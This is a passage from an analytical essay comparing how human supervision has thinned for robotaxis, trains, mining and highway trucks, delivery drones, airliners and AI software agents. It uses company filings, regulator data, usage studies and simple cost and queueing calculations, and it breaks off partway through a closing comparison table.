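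Automating the analysis of video would save the most staff. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to have software pick out objects in drone footage. CSET, the Georgetown centre, reported in a 2024 study that about 20 people using Maven's software at an Army headquarters could, in exercises, match the targeting work of a cell of some 2,000 during the Iraq war. That estimate comes from users and concerns a headquarters that chooses targets for artillery and aircraft, so it can't be applied directly to a Reaper patrol. If even a small part of that saving carried over, it would cut far more staff than having one pilot fly four drones.

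## Robotaxis and their remote helpers

Robotaxis are the best evidence that full autonomy is achievable, at least for the act of driving. Robotaxi companies have moved the driver out of the car and kept only a few remote staff for every hundred vehicles, whereas the US Air Force ended up needing more people when it moved its pilots out of the aircraft.

### Waymo's fleet in 2026

Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day and 50 percent more than a year earlier. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, took the figures from data that Waymo files with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid rides in the state. But total rides from July to September were 3 percent lower than in the previous quarter, and Waymo had kept its cars off freeways for more than two months,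 until the end of July. The cars still drove 18 percent more miles than in the previous quarter, nearly half of them without a passenger.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the company had 3,000 vehicles and gave over 400,000 rides a week across the country. It served six cities at the time. In August the CPUC (2026) approved a large expansion in California, and by early September Waymo was open in 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) put the fleet at about 4,000 in October and reported a plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reported that Waymo also wanted 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks. Car companies have a poor record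 of meeting dated promises, so these targets deserve some doubt, but the existing service doesn't depend on them.

### Removing the safety monitor

Companies usually put a safety monitor in each car before they run the cars empty. The best-known failure of this arrangement was in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. At 40 mph a car covers about 100 metres in that time, more than enough to stop. But the software kept reclassifying her, from vehicle to unknown object to bicycle, and each change disrupted its prediction of her path.

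Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and relied on the monitor to step in. The monitor was looking at a phone. Uber had also cut the number of employees in each test car from two to one a few months earlier. Investigators blamed the monitor's distraction as well as Uber's weak oversight and its failure to guard against the complacency that vigilance research predicts.

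Tesla went through the same stage later. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, says Tesla began removing the monitors from its Austin service on 22 January 2026, seven months after launch. Most of the monitors seem to have stayed until the summer. On 20 August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) still reported only that the fleet appeared to be driving without them.

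The mileage then rose quickly. According to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026), Tesla reported 380,000 unsupervised miles in late July and over a million by 3 September, in six cities in Texas and Florida. Motorhead puts the total at nearly two million by the end of September, about half of what Waymo's fleet drove in one week in February.

Tesla gave no fleet size with these figures, but the mileage allows a rough estimate. Waymo's cars each averaged about 1,300 miles a week in February. At that rate, Tesla would have needed around 80 unsupervised cars in August and 170 in September. It would have needed more if its cars spent more time parked than Waymo's.

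In California, however, Tesla's San Francisco Bay Area rides still have a person supervising in the car, and they run under the kind of permit a limousine company holds. A CPUC official said in March that Tesla "is not operating an autonomous vehicle service" in the state, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*. A passenger who orders a Tesla robotaxi may therefore get a supervised car in San Francisco and an unsupervised one in Dallas.

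### How remote assistance works

An empty robotaxi still has people it can call on. Seven companies, among them Aurora (2026), which makes driverless trucks, described these people in letters to Senator Edward Markey in February and March. Most of them provide remote assistance, in which a distant human answers a vehicle's questions or suggests a path while the vehicle keeps driving itself. Waymo's letter gives the most detail. Suppose that a delivery van is blocking a lane:

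1. The car's software cannot tell whether the van is parked or about to move, so it sends a request. It may do this even when it could carry on alone.
2. Waymo's system assigns the request to a free agent who has passed a test for that type of question.
3. The agent looks at the scene and answers, or suggests a path round the van. The car keeps making its own driving decisions in the meantime, and in most cases its software resolves the question before the agent replies.
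4. The software checks the suggestion against what its sensors detect. If a cyclist is about to enter the suggested path, the car waits.
5. The agent returns to a pool, and the next request may come from a different car.

An exchange between the car and a remote agent takes seconds, and no one watches the car between requests. A safety monitor is on the loop for everything the car does, but a remote agent is out of the loop for steering, braking and avoiding collisions. The agent is in the loop only for a few decisions, such as when a car stops at a dead traffic light and waits for permission to cross.

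In remote driving, by contrast, a distant human steers and brakes the vehicle directly, so any delay in the connection matters. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on the companies' replies, cites research finding that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car travels four metres in that time at 30 mph but 1.3 metres at 10 mph, which probably explains why Tesla limits its remote drivers to 10 mph.

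| Company | Can remote staff drive the car? | Where they work | One-way delay, in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | No, apart from an emergency tool that moves a stopped car at 2 mph | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad |
| Tesla | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph | Austin and Palo Alto | Not given |
| Zoox | No | United States | Up to 333 |
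| May Mobility | No | Ann Arbor, Michigan | 100–140, at worst 500 |
| Nuro | No | United States | 200 |

As of February, Waymo had never used its emergency tool outside training. About half of its agents were in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. Markey's office considers this an unnecessary risk and points out that the delay is two-thirds longer for overseas agents, but the difference is only a tenth of a second, which matters little when the car controls its own brakes. The agents' unfamiliarity with American roads seems a better reason for concern.

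### What remote staff get wrong

Tesla has reported five crashes to the federal government in which a remote driver was at the controls, three of them after the company began removing monitors. In four of the five, according to Motorhead, the car had stopped or could not proceed by itself. So remote drivers were taking over in situations the software could not handle, with less information than a driver in the seat would have. Waymo and Zoox have filed more than 2,700 crash reports since 2021, and none describes someone driving remotely at the time.

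That record does not cover bad advice. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent an agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered no, and the car drove past the bus with its stop arms still out, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. No crash occurred, and five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally.

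Markey's office asks whether the agent lacked an American licence or saw outdated images. A missing licence seems unlikely for someone working in Michigan. The bus was standing still with its arms extended, so a delay of a fraction of a second should not have mattered. The more worrying explanation is human error, because the software had stopped the car correctly and the agent then sent it on.

The companies assure Markey that their software will reject unsafe advice. This is plausible when a suggested path would hit a cyclist, because the car's sensors can detect the cyclist. It is much less reassuring when the car has asked for help identifying something, because software that cannot tell whether a bus is loading children has little basis for overruling a person who says it isn't.

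Agents also take charge after an accident. When a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, the software braked, and remote agents had no chance to prevent the collision. An agent in Michigan then called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

### How often the cars need help

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars get remote help. The fullest disclosure so far came from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, while it was in crisis. In October 2023 one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian about six metres in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits.

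A month later the New York Times reported that Cruise employed about 1.5 operations workers per vehicle and that staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, replied that the cars were getting remote help 2 to 4 percent of the time. The company also told CNBC that it had roughly one remote assistant on duty for every 15 to 20 cars. These figures are compatible because the 1.5 workers per vehicle included many who never assisted a car remotely. Many readers wrongly took the 1.5 figure to mean that Cruise had replaced each driver with more than one hidden worker.

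Waymo told Markey that its operator-to-vehicle ratio was confidential, but in the same letter it reported about 70 agents on duty and just over 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. That is more than twice as many cars per agent as Cruise had, but it includes many cars that are parked or charging at any given time. Waymo's cars drive four million miles a week. If they average 15 mph, which is an assumption, about 1,600 are moving at once, or 23 per agent.

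The CPUC data partly answer the question that Waymo would not answer. From July to September 2026, the company's remote staff helped stopped cars in California 161,824 times. That is about four times per 100 rides, or once every 200 miles. The number of requests for help must be higher, because a car can send one without stopping.

Waymo told Markey that software improvements had "materially reduced" requests per mile. Hubbard found 4.9 assisted stops per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Both statements can be true, since Waymo was referring to all requests over a longer period. Expansion also creates new problems as fast as engineers fix old ones. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that as Waymo enters more cities, its cars keep encountering situations the software is not prepared for.

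At California's rate of assisted stops per mile, Waymo's nationwide mileage in February would have produced about 120 an hour, or fewer than two for each agent on duty. The agents must therefore spend most of their time handling other requests, such as checking whether a passenger has left a mess, or waiting for the next one, which is a necessary part of the job.

### How many helpers a fleet needs

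Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company runs 1,000 cars, each car sends a request every two hours, and a helper spends one minute on each request. Then

workload = 1,000 × 0.5 requests an hour × 1 minute = 500 minutes an hour = 8.3 helpers' work

Nine helpers could keep up on average. But requests arrive unevenly, and a helper who had nothing to do at 5 p.m. cannot put those idle minutes towards a rush at 5:10. Telephone companies have faced the same problem for over a century, and they use a formula worked out by the Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang to calculate the chance that a caller has to wait. The average wait follows from it:

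average wait = chance of waiting × handling time ÷ (helpers − workload)

With nine helpers, a request has a 76 percent chance of waiting, so the average wait is 0.76 × 60 ÷ 0.67, or about 68 seconds. The table's figures apply if requests arrive at random and handling times vary around one minute.

| Helpers on duty | Time each spends busy | Requests that must wait | Average wait over all requests |
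|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 93% | 76% | 68 seconds |
| 10 | 83% | 49% | 18 seconds |
| 12 | 69% | 18% | 3 seconds |
| 15 | 56% | 3% | 0.2 seconds |

A car that waits for a minute at a junction blocks the traffic behind it, so the company would probably want at least 12 helpers on duty, even though each would be idle almost a third of the time. Keeping 12 helpers on duty around the clock takes about 50 employees, at 4.2 per position.

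Large fleets need fewer helpers per car. A fleet of 10,000 cars would create enough work to occupy 83 helpers full time. About 95 helpers would keep waits at least as short as 12 do for 1,000 cars, because the random peaks in demand from so many cars partly cancel out. The company would go from 83 cars per helper to about 105 without improving its software.

### The San Francisco blackout

All of this assumes that cars run into trouble independently. On 20 December 2025 a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but in some cases they first ask an agent to confirm. From about 5 p.m. there were far more of these requests than usual, and agents took longer to answer. Waymo (2026) told the CPUC that it suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

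Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of these had ordinary causes, such as traffic jams. In over 96 percent of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. The cars also successfully crossed more than 7,000 dead traffic signals that day, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

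The city's account, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), is less comforting. It reports that a stalled Waymo blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, and that another held up a public transport vehicle for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars by hand, while the city counted at least four. The city's figures are probably too low as well, because its staff had more urgent work than recording stalled taxis.

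Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose that 200 of the invented fleet's 1,000 cars are in a blackout, and that each drives for three minutes between dead traffic lights and needs a minute of a helper's time at every one. The company would need at least 57 helpers. If it had 12 and all the cars shared one queue, every request would wait about 26 minutes, including those from the 800 cars in districts where the lights still work. The waits would be longer if a waiting car could send further requests.

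No company will keep 45 extra helpers on duty for a blackout that may come once in several years. Waymo chose instead to reduce the number of requests from its cars. It added an alert for sudden surges in requests about dead signals, and a way to mark a district as blacked out so that cars there send fewer confirmation requests. Zoox told Markey that it makes fewer cars available to passengers when its helpers are overloaded. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, told Insurance Journal that regulators should control how companies use remote help.

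The blackout also fits Bradshaw and colleagues' distinction between ability and permission. The software could cross dead junctions and did so thousands of times, but many cars stood still because Waymo required them, as a safeguard, to wait for a person's approval. In this case, supervision made the fleet less reliable when the city needed clear streets.

### Why the last helpers stay

Removing the remote helpers would save robotaxi companies very little compared with what they saved by removing drivers. Suppose each driver or helper costs $60,000 a year, an invented figure. Keeping a driver in a taxi for 16 hours a day would take 2.8 people and cost $168,000 a year, or $24 a ride at Waymo's February average of about 133 rides per car per week. Staffing Waymo's 70 seats for remote helpers around the clock would cost about $18 million a year, or 85 cents a ride. The helpers' true cost is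 probably lower, since half of them work in the Philippines.

At 85 cents a ride, the helpers would have cost about $3.5 million for California's 4.08 million rides from July to September, or $21 for each assisted stop. If sending an employee to a stuck car cost $100, the helpers would pay for themselves if at least about one in five of those stops would otherwise have required a visit. This estimate leaves out the consequences of blocking an ambulance, which could include losing the permit to operate.

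Vogt made the same argument in 2023. He said Cruise's cars received remote help for 2 to 4 percent of driving time, and that reducing this much further would bring little financial benefit because it was already so low. The last few percent would also be the hardest for engineers to eliminate, because the remaining situations are rare and each provides little data to learn from.

Companies also have a legal reason to keep someone available. Since 1 July 2026, California has required driverless cars to have a voice link that lets emergency workers talk to a remote human, according to a California Legislature analysis. Companies need some staff to meet this rule, but very few could be enough.

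### Why private cars still have drivers

Most people who own a car with automated driving still have to supervise it, because the usual product is a level 2 system. Markey's office notes that Tesla's version requires constant supervision, even though it is called Full Self-Driving. Tesla also runs unsupervised taxis, which use a modified version of the same software.

The operating domain accounts for part of the difference. A robotaxi company can choose a few cities, map them in detail, route its cars around difficult streets and keep them off the road in a snowstorm. Someone who buys a car expects to drive it in the mountains in January, so software for private cars has to handle a much wider range of conditions, or hand over to the driver when it can't.

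Liability also matters, because responsibility moves towards the manufacturer if nobody has to watch the road. With a level 2 system, the driver is normally responsible for what the car does, although courts can also hold the manufacturer liable for a defect. Mercedes-Benz accepted responsibility for a level 3 system it began selling in Germany in 2022, but only on certain motorways and at low speeds. A robotaxi company carries a similar risk across the few thousand cars it controls, while a carmaker would carry it across millions it has sold.

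Maintenance is easier in a fleet too. Waymo's cars return to depots where mechanics and cleaners look after them. A private owner may drive for weeks with a dirty camera or worn tyres, or have a windscreen replaced by someone who doesn't realign the sensor behind it. A manufacturer that promised owners unsupervised driving would have to detect such faults reliably or stop the car from driving itself.

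The last reason is that the supervisor in a private car is unpaid. The owner will be in the car anyway, so a manufacturer that makes supervision unnecessary saves no wages and can only charge more for the freedom to read or sleep. A taxi company that removes the driver, however, saves the driver's wages, which are the largest part of the fare.

This unpaid supervision has the weaknesses that Uber discovered in Tempe. Motorhead counts 950 crashes from January to September 2026 in which airbags deployed while Tesla's driver assistance was in use, about 2.7 times as many as in the same months of 2025. Owners also drove many more miles with the system, so the increase does not prove that it became more dangerous, though Motorhead argues that crashes rose faster than mileage. Tesla claims that its system has far fewer serious collisions than human drivers. Neither comparison separates the software's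 performance from the supervising driver's, so neither shows whether the software would be safe without the driver.

The arrangement may not last. Nuro told Markey that it is developing level 4 systems for personally owned vehicles as well as taxis. A manufacturer could overcome the obstacles to unsupervised private cars described above with a restricted operating domain, insurance and compulsory inspections.

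### Thinner supervision or late autonomy?

Markey's office believes that remote help undermines the companies' claims to autonomy. On this view, human supervision continues in a reduced form, with a remote employee covering dozens of cars in place of a driver in each. Substantial evidence supports this view. Every American company that answered Markey employs remote helpers, and the school bus case shows that their decisions can change what a car does. When the helpers could not keep up in San Francisco, many of the hundreds of cars in the affected area stopped in the road.

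Waymo says its software is the driver and its agents only give advice. On this view, the forecast of driverless cars came true, but late. Ford, for example, promised level 4 automation, which allows remote assistance. Public driverless rides began about three years after the date Sergey Brin had forecast, and routine service in many cities took several more years. But by 2026, people were taking more than a million rides a month in cars that nobody, on board or remotely, was steering, braking or continuously watching.

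Waymo's reading fits the evidence better for driving itself. No human selects, approves or monitors the ordinary turns, stops and lane changes, so these actions meet the definition of full autonomy. The operator-to-vehicle ratio has also fallen sharply, from one driver per car to one agent per 43 cars, which counts against the persistence of supervision. Markey's office is right about a smaller set of decisions, in which the car waits for an answer or needs rescuing. Few forecasters gave a date by which those decisions would need no human, so the fact that they still need one does not show that a forecast was wrong.

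At February's ratio, a fleet of 20,000 Waymo cars would need about 470 agents on duty. If Waymo still uses that many when it reaches that size, its software will need as much help per car as it did in early 2026, allowing for the small efficiencies of a larger fleet. If it uses only 100, supervision will have thinned to one agent for every 200 cars.

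## Trucks, mines, trains, airliners and software agents

Unstaffed trains began carrying passengers in Kobe, Japan, in 1981, and Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in 2020. Airliners had autopilots long before either, but still need two pilots. Mature technology evidently isn't enough to end on-site supervision, which here means a person in the vehicle, near it or, for software, at the keyboard.

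| Case | First regular service without a person on the spot | Scale | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metros | 1981, Kobe | 64 lines in 42 cities in 2018 | Watch the line from a control room; reach broken-down trains |
| Mining trucks | 2008, northern Chile | Over 2,000 trucks by 2024 | Direct the fleet remotely; recover stuck trucks |
| Highway trucks | 2025, Texas | 25 Aurora trucks in July 2026, a few of them a model that needs no observer | Give remote help; ride along in some cabs |
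| Delivery drones | 2016, Rwanda | Over a million deliveries by one company by 2024 | Load the drones; watch several at once |
| Airliners | None | About 40 million flights a year | Two pilots fly or monitor every flight |
| Software agents | Gradual, no clear date | Hundreds of thousands of users of one product | Approve actions, interrupt, check results |

### Metros

Trains on London's Victoria line have driven themselves between stations since the line opened in 1968, but an operator in the cab still closes the doors and presses the buttons that start the train. Kobe's Port Liner began running without an operator on board in 1981, and Lille, in France, opened the first full driverless metro in 1983.

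On a modern driverless line, each train reports its position by radio, and a central computer replies with the furthest point the train may travel to. An onboard computer brakes the train if it is about to pass that point. Many lines have glass doors along the platform to keep passengers from falling onto the track. A train that loses contact stops, and the system holds the trains behind it. Controllers watch the whole line and can halt it, but they don't approve ordinary starts and stops.

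The safeguards sometimes fail. In June 2019 an unstaffed train in Yokohama set off in the wrong direction because of a broken wire and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen people. A driver might have noticed in time to brake.

UITP, the international association of public transport operators, found that only about 7 percent of the world's metro track was driverless in 2018, 37 years after Kobe's line opened. The main obstacle is the cost of converting old lines, which need new signalling, altered trains and usually platform doors. Paris finished converting its Line 1 in 2012 while passengers kept using it, but many cities with older networks have kept their drivers. Unions have also resisted. A forecast in 1981 that metros would soon go driverless would have been right about many new lines but far too early for most trains.

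### Mining trucks

In 2008 Codelco, Chile's state copper company, began running driverless Komatsu trucks at a mine in the Atacama Desert. Trucks of this type can carry around 300 tonnes. Software gives each truck a route and keeps it clear of the others, and the truck stops if its sensors detect something in the way. Rio Tinto directs the trucks at its Australian iron mines from Perth, about 1,500 km away.

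A mine owner controls who enters and can require every vehicle to carry a transmitter that reports its position. This greatly simplifies the software's task, though it doesn't prevent every accident. In 2014 a driverless truck at an Australian mine collided with a water cart driven by a person.

Drivers are also expensive at remote Australian mines, because mining companies have to fly them in and house them. Rio Tinto said that in 2017 each of its driverless trucks worked about 700 hours more than a truck with a driver, at around 15 percent lower cost. Those are the company's own figures, but it kept buying the trucks, which suggests the savings were real.

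Even so, Rio Tinto missed its automation deadlines. In 2011 it planned to have 150 driverless trucks within about four years, but by the end of 2017 it had roughly 80. It had also planned to finish automating its iron-ore trains by 2015, but the first loaded train without a driver ran in July 2018. Both projects did eventually take drivers out of the cabs, but they were years late despite having private land, rich owners and costly drivers, which are about the best conditions automation is likely to get.

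### Highway trucks

Since December 2024, the truck automation company Kodiak AI has run trucks with empty cabs for Atlas Energy Solutions, hauling sand on oilfield roads in the Permian Basin of west Texas. But on the interstate between Dallas and Houston, its trucks still carried an observer in September 2026, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026). By then Kodiak had driven 3.5 million miles on that route with safety drivers, and it said its trucks were completing the trip without the observer taking control.

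Kodiak planned to remove the observer by the end of 2026. It first wanted to finish its "safety case", a structured collection of claims and evidence that the truck can run safely without anyone on board. In August, it estimated that the case was 93 percent complete. Heavy Duty Trucking points out that this is Kodiak's own measure, and the last 7 percent could contain the hardest items.

In 2021, Aurora expected to launch driverless trucks in late 2023. It launched them between Dallas and Houston in April 2025, but less than three weeks after the company announced the launch, a person was back in the driver's seat, according to Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* (2025). In *Updating Our Driverless Operations* (2025), Aurora's chief executive, Urmson, wrote that Paccar, which made the trucks, had asked for the change because of "certain prototype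 parts" in the vehicle. He insisted that safety did not require it. An observer who had already been riding in the back on some trips moved to the front.

The observer had no driving duties, and the software was to pull the truck over by itself if something went wrong. That made the observer more a witness than a safety monitor, though somebody in the driver's seat can presumably still reach the brake. Aurora still called these trips driverless. Its *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reports 370,000 driverless miles by April 2026 and describes running without the "partner-requested observer" as something its next trucks would make possible, so nearly all of those miles must have had a person in the driver's seat. Even by Aurora's own definition, only about 7 percent of its trucks' 5.3 million commercial miles were driverless.

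Aurora solved the problem by buying tractors from another manufacturer, International. A contractor fitted them with Aurora's equipment, and by late July some were running with nobody behind the wheel, according to Aurora (2026). TTNews' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026) reported that Urmson told analysts 25 trucks were operating, of which "a handful" were the new model. The day before Urmson spoke, Paccar's chief executive had said Paccar did not yet plan to take drivers out. Aurora aimed to have about 200 driverless trucks by the end of December, eight times as many trucks as it had in July. It had reached 10 the previous December, then cut the number to free trucks for testing new routes.

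Mogg (2026), in *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks*, put Aurora's total since launch at more than half a million miles by September. That is a small amount of evidence about serious crashes. Statisticians use a simple rule for systems that have not yet failed:

highest plausible failure rate = 3 ÷ number of miles without a failure

Aurora counted no collisions that it blamed on its software in its first 370,000 driverless miles, so it could rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a rate of such collisions higher than about one per 120,000 miles. Large trucks in the United States have a fatal crash roughly once in 57 million miles. Showing with the same confidence that a driverless truck is no worse would take about 170 million miles without a fatal crash. Aurora's busiest trucks each cover around 225,000 miles a year, so a fleet of 200 trucks driving that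 much would need almost four years. Companies therefore have to rely heavily on track tests, simulation and less serious incidents, and a cautious manufacturer such as Paccar can reasonably ask to wait.

The financial case for removing the driver is strong on long routes. US law limits truckers to 11 hours of driving before a 10-hour rest. At an average of 60 mph, a 1,000-mile trip takes about 17 hours of driving, so a lone driver needs at least 27 hours, including the rest. Aurora's *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026) says its trucks can do far more work than a traditional driver on such a route, between Fort Worth and Phoenix. The potential saving has yet to appear in the company's accounts, since it had $2 million in revenue and lost $270 million in the second quarter of 2026.

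Rules account for some of the remaining drivers, mainly in California. The state banned tests of automated trucks weighing over 10,000 pounds until 28 April 2026 and still requires a safety driver in them, according to *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026). The Teamsters union sued in August to have the new regulations repealed. Texas allowed empty cabs the whole time Aurora had observers on board, so state law cannot explain why they were there.

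### Delivery drones

In December 2013 Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, said that drones might be delivering parcels in four or five years. Amazon took nine years to begin a small drone delivery service in two American towns, about four years longer than he had forecast. But Zipline, a California company, started flying blood to hospitals in Rwanda by drone in October 2016, sooner than he had forecast.

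Zipline's staff load a package and launch the aircraft, which follows a planned route, drops the package by parachute and returns. Nobody steers it, but a remote pilot watches several flights and can send an aircraft home or end its flight.

The ordinary American rule for small drones allows a pilot to fly only one at a time and requires someone to keep it in sight. Delivery companies work under exemptions, and the number of aircraft allowed per pilot varies by approval. By 2025 Percepto, which inspects industrial sites, had permission for one operator to oversee 30 drones. In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration proposed a general rule in which a "flight coordinator" would oversee automated flights. The rule would limit each delivery company with the simpler of two kinds of approval to a fleet of 100 aircraft.

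One pilot per drone would make most deliveries too expensive. If a pilot costs $60 an hour (an illustrative figure) and each drone makes three deliveries an hour, supervision adds $20 to every delivery. With 20 drones per pilot, it adds $1. Delivery drones are also light, which limits the damage when one crashes. Large military drones have kept a crew for each aircraft far longer, but they carry weapons and cost tens of millions of dollars.

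### Airliners

Airliners still have pilots in 2026, although extrapolating from two early milestones in automatic flight would have predicted pilotless ones well before then. In 1947 an American military transport crossed the Atlantic on autopilot, including take-off and landing. In 1965 a British airliner made the first automatic landing with paying passengers.

A long-distance airliner in the 1950s might carry two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Better instruments and computers replaced all but the pilots, and by the 1980s new airliners needed only those two. Crew size has not fallen in the 40 years since, although software now flies most of a typical journey.

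Manufacturers have tried to go further. Under one proposal, "extended minimum-crew operations", one pilot would rest during the cruise while the other flew alone. European officials had considered 2027 as a possible start. But in June 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published research, led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, which could not show that this would be as safe as current practice in today's cockpits. A pilot alone might fall asleep or become ill unnoticed, and would have nobody to catch a mistake. The resting pilot, if woken in an emergency, would need time to become fully alert. Toilet breaks were also a problem. Using one pilot for the whole flight would raise the same difficulties for longer. The agency turned instead to cockpit technology that might help a full crew.

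When something goes wrong, a driverless train can stop and a truck can pull onto the hard shoulder, but an airliner has to land first. Airliners otherwise operate in a fairly controlled environment, with planned routes and controllers who keep them apart. They still have pilots, though, while some taxis already run without drivers, so a controlled environment isn't enough to remove the human operator.

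Removing the second pilot from an airliner would also save little money. If that pilot costs $150 an hour, the saving on a three-hour flight with 150 passengers would be $450, or $3 per passenger. If a crash costs $1 billion, counting the lives lost, the second pilot would justify the expense by preventing one crash in 2.2 million flights.

Illness alone might justify the cost of a second pilot. Australia's transport safety bureau found that a pilot became incapacitated on about one in every 34,000 large airline flights between 2010 and 2014. With one pilot instead of two, the chance would halve, so 2.2 million single-pilot flights would have about 33 such cases. A second pilot would be worth the cost if just one of those cases would otherwise end in a crash. Most of the illnesses are stomach upsets, and some of those pilots could still have landed. Automatic emergency landing, which Garmin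 has sold for small aircraft since 2020, would weaken the argument further if it worked on airliners, but it wouldn't replace a colleague who notices a wrong altitude setting.

### Software agents

An AI agent is a model with tools that let it run programs, change files or send messages as well as produce text. The most complete public measurements come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyses Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and 998,481 actions by agents that customers built on Anthropic's models.

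The median stretch of unsupervised work, from a user's instruction to the agent's next stop, lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one stretch in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Because the rise was smooth across model releases, Anthropic concluded that users had been giving the agent less freedom than it could handle.

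Experienced users supervise differently.

| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent acts without asking for approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5% | About 9% |

In the first row, newer users had fewer than 50 sessions and experienced users had about 750. Anthropic interprets the pattern as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening when needed. In the terms used for weapons systems, this is a shift from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop".

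That is plausible, but there are other explanations. People who reach 750 sessions are enthusiasts, who may have trusted the agent more from the beginning. If they also give it longer tasks, each turn allows more time to interrupt, so interruptions per minute may not have risen. The product asks for approval by default, and some of the change may just reflect users finding the setting that turns this off. Nearly 60 percent of experienced users' sessions still involved some manual approval.

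Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is better evidence that people can intervene less without getting worse results, though the staff are not typical users and Anthropic sells the product. The agent also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it.

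In the wider sample, 73 percent of actions seemed to have a human in the loop in some way. The share fell from 87 percent for the simplest tasks to 67 percent for the most complex. Supervision was therefore least common on the tasks where mistakes might be hardest to spot, partly because people don't want to approve hundreds of steps. A Claude model made these classifications from data that didn't show whether a person checked the finished work. All the figures predate the much more capable agents of late 2026, so people probably supervise less now. In a later Anthropic study, Claude Code's users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it.

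Approval of a software agent's requests can be as superficial as approval at a Patriot console. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, one participant admitted approving requests without much thought when "in a rush to deliver something". Another said that following an agent too closely turned the user into "more of a maintainer of AI". *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers also supervise in ways that approval counts can't measure, beginning before the agent starts, when they configure it and plan the task.

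### Errors that can be undone

Checking an action is worthwhile when

chance of error × share of errors caught × cost of an error > cost of checking

Suppose a person paid $60 an hour takes two minutes to do a check, so each check costs $2. The other numbers below are also invented.

| Agent's action | Chance of error | Share caught | Cost of an error | Value of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits a trial copy of a program | 5% | 60% | $20 | $0.60 |
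| Emails a customer | 2% | 60% | $500 | $6 |
| Deletes a live database | 0.1% | 60% | $100,000 | $60 |

Checking the edit loses money, even though the agent gets edits wrong more often than other actions, because programmers keep old versions and can restore them. Checking the deletion would still be worthwhile if the agent became 20 times more reliable. But if a hurried supervisor caught only 1 percent of wrong deletions, the check would be worth $1, which is less than it costs.

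Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of agents' actions were irreversible. If software could reliably identify those in advance, a person could review just one action in 125 and still have a chance to stop every permanent mistake. A long session of 1,000 actions would still require eight reviews at that average rate.

When errors do little harm, a company can also measure a system's reliability by letting it fail and counting the failures. It can give an agent 300 tasks on a trial copy in a day, and if none fails, the failure rate is below about 1 percent by the same rule of three. An airline can't remove its second pilots for a month to see what happens. With two pilots, airliners have roughly one fatal accident in 6 million flights, so showing that one pilot is no worse would take 18 million flights without a fatal accident, or more than five months of the world's air traffic.

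The main weakness of the argument is that an error can be undone only if somebody notices it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tested people on agent-written programs with silent defects, such as faulty refund logic. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work would not necessarily reveal the fault. People did better in a second round, apparently because they chose more relevant checks and understood the results better, not because they checked more often. A wrong refund rule that runs unnoticed for six months may do far more harm than an email that can't be unsent.

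### Testing four explanations

The table shows what each explanation predicts for the person on the spot, based on the evidence above. Some of these judgments are debatable. "Mixed" means the explanation supports opposite predictions.

| Case | Controlled surroundings | Cost of an error | Cost of the human | Rules | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
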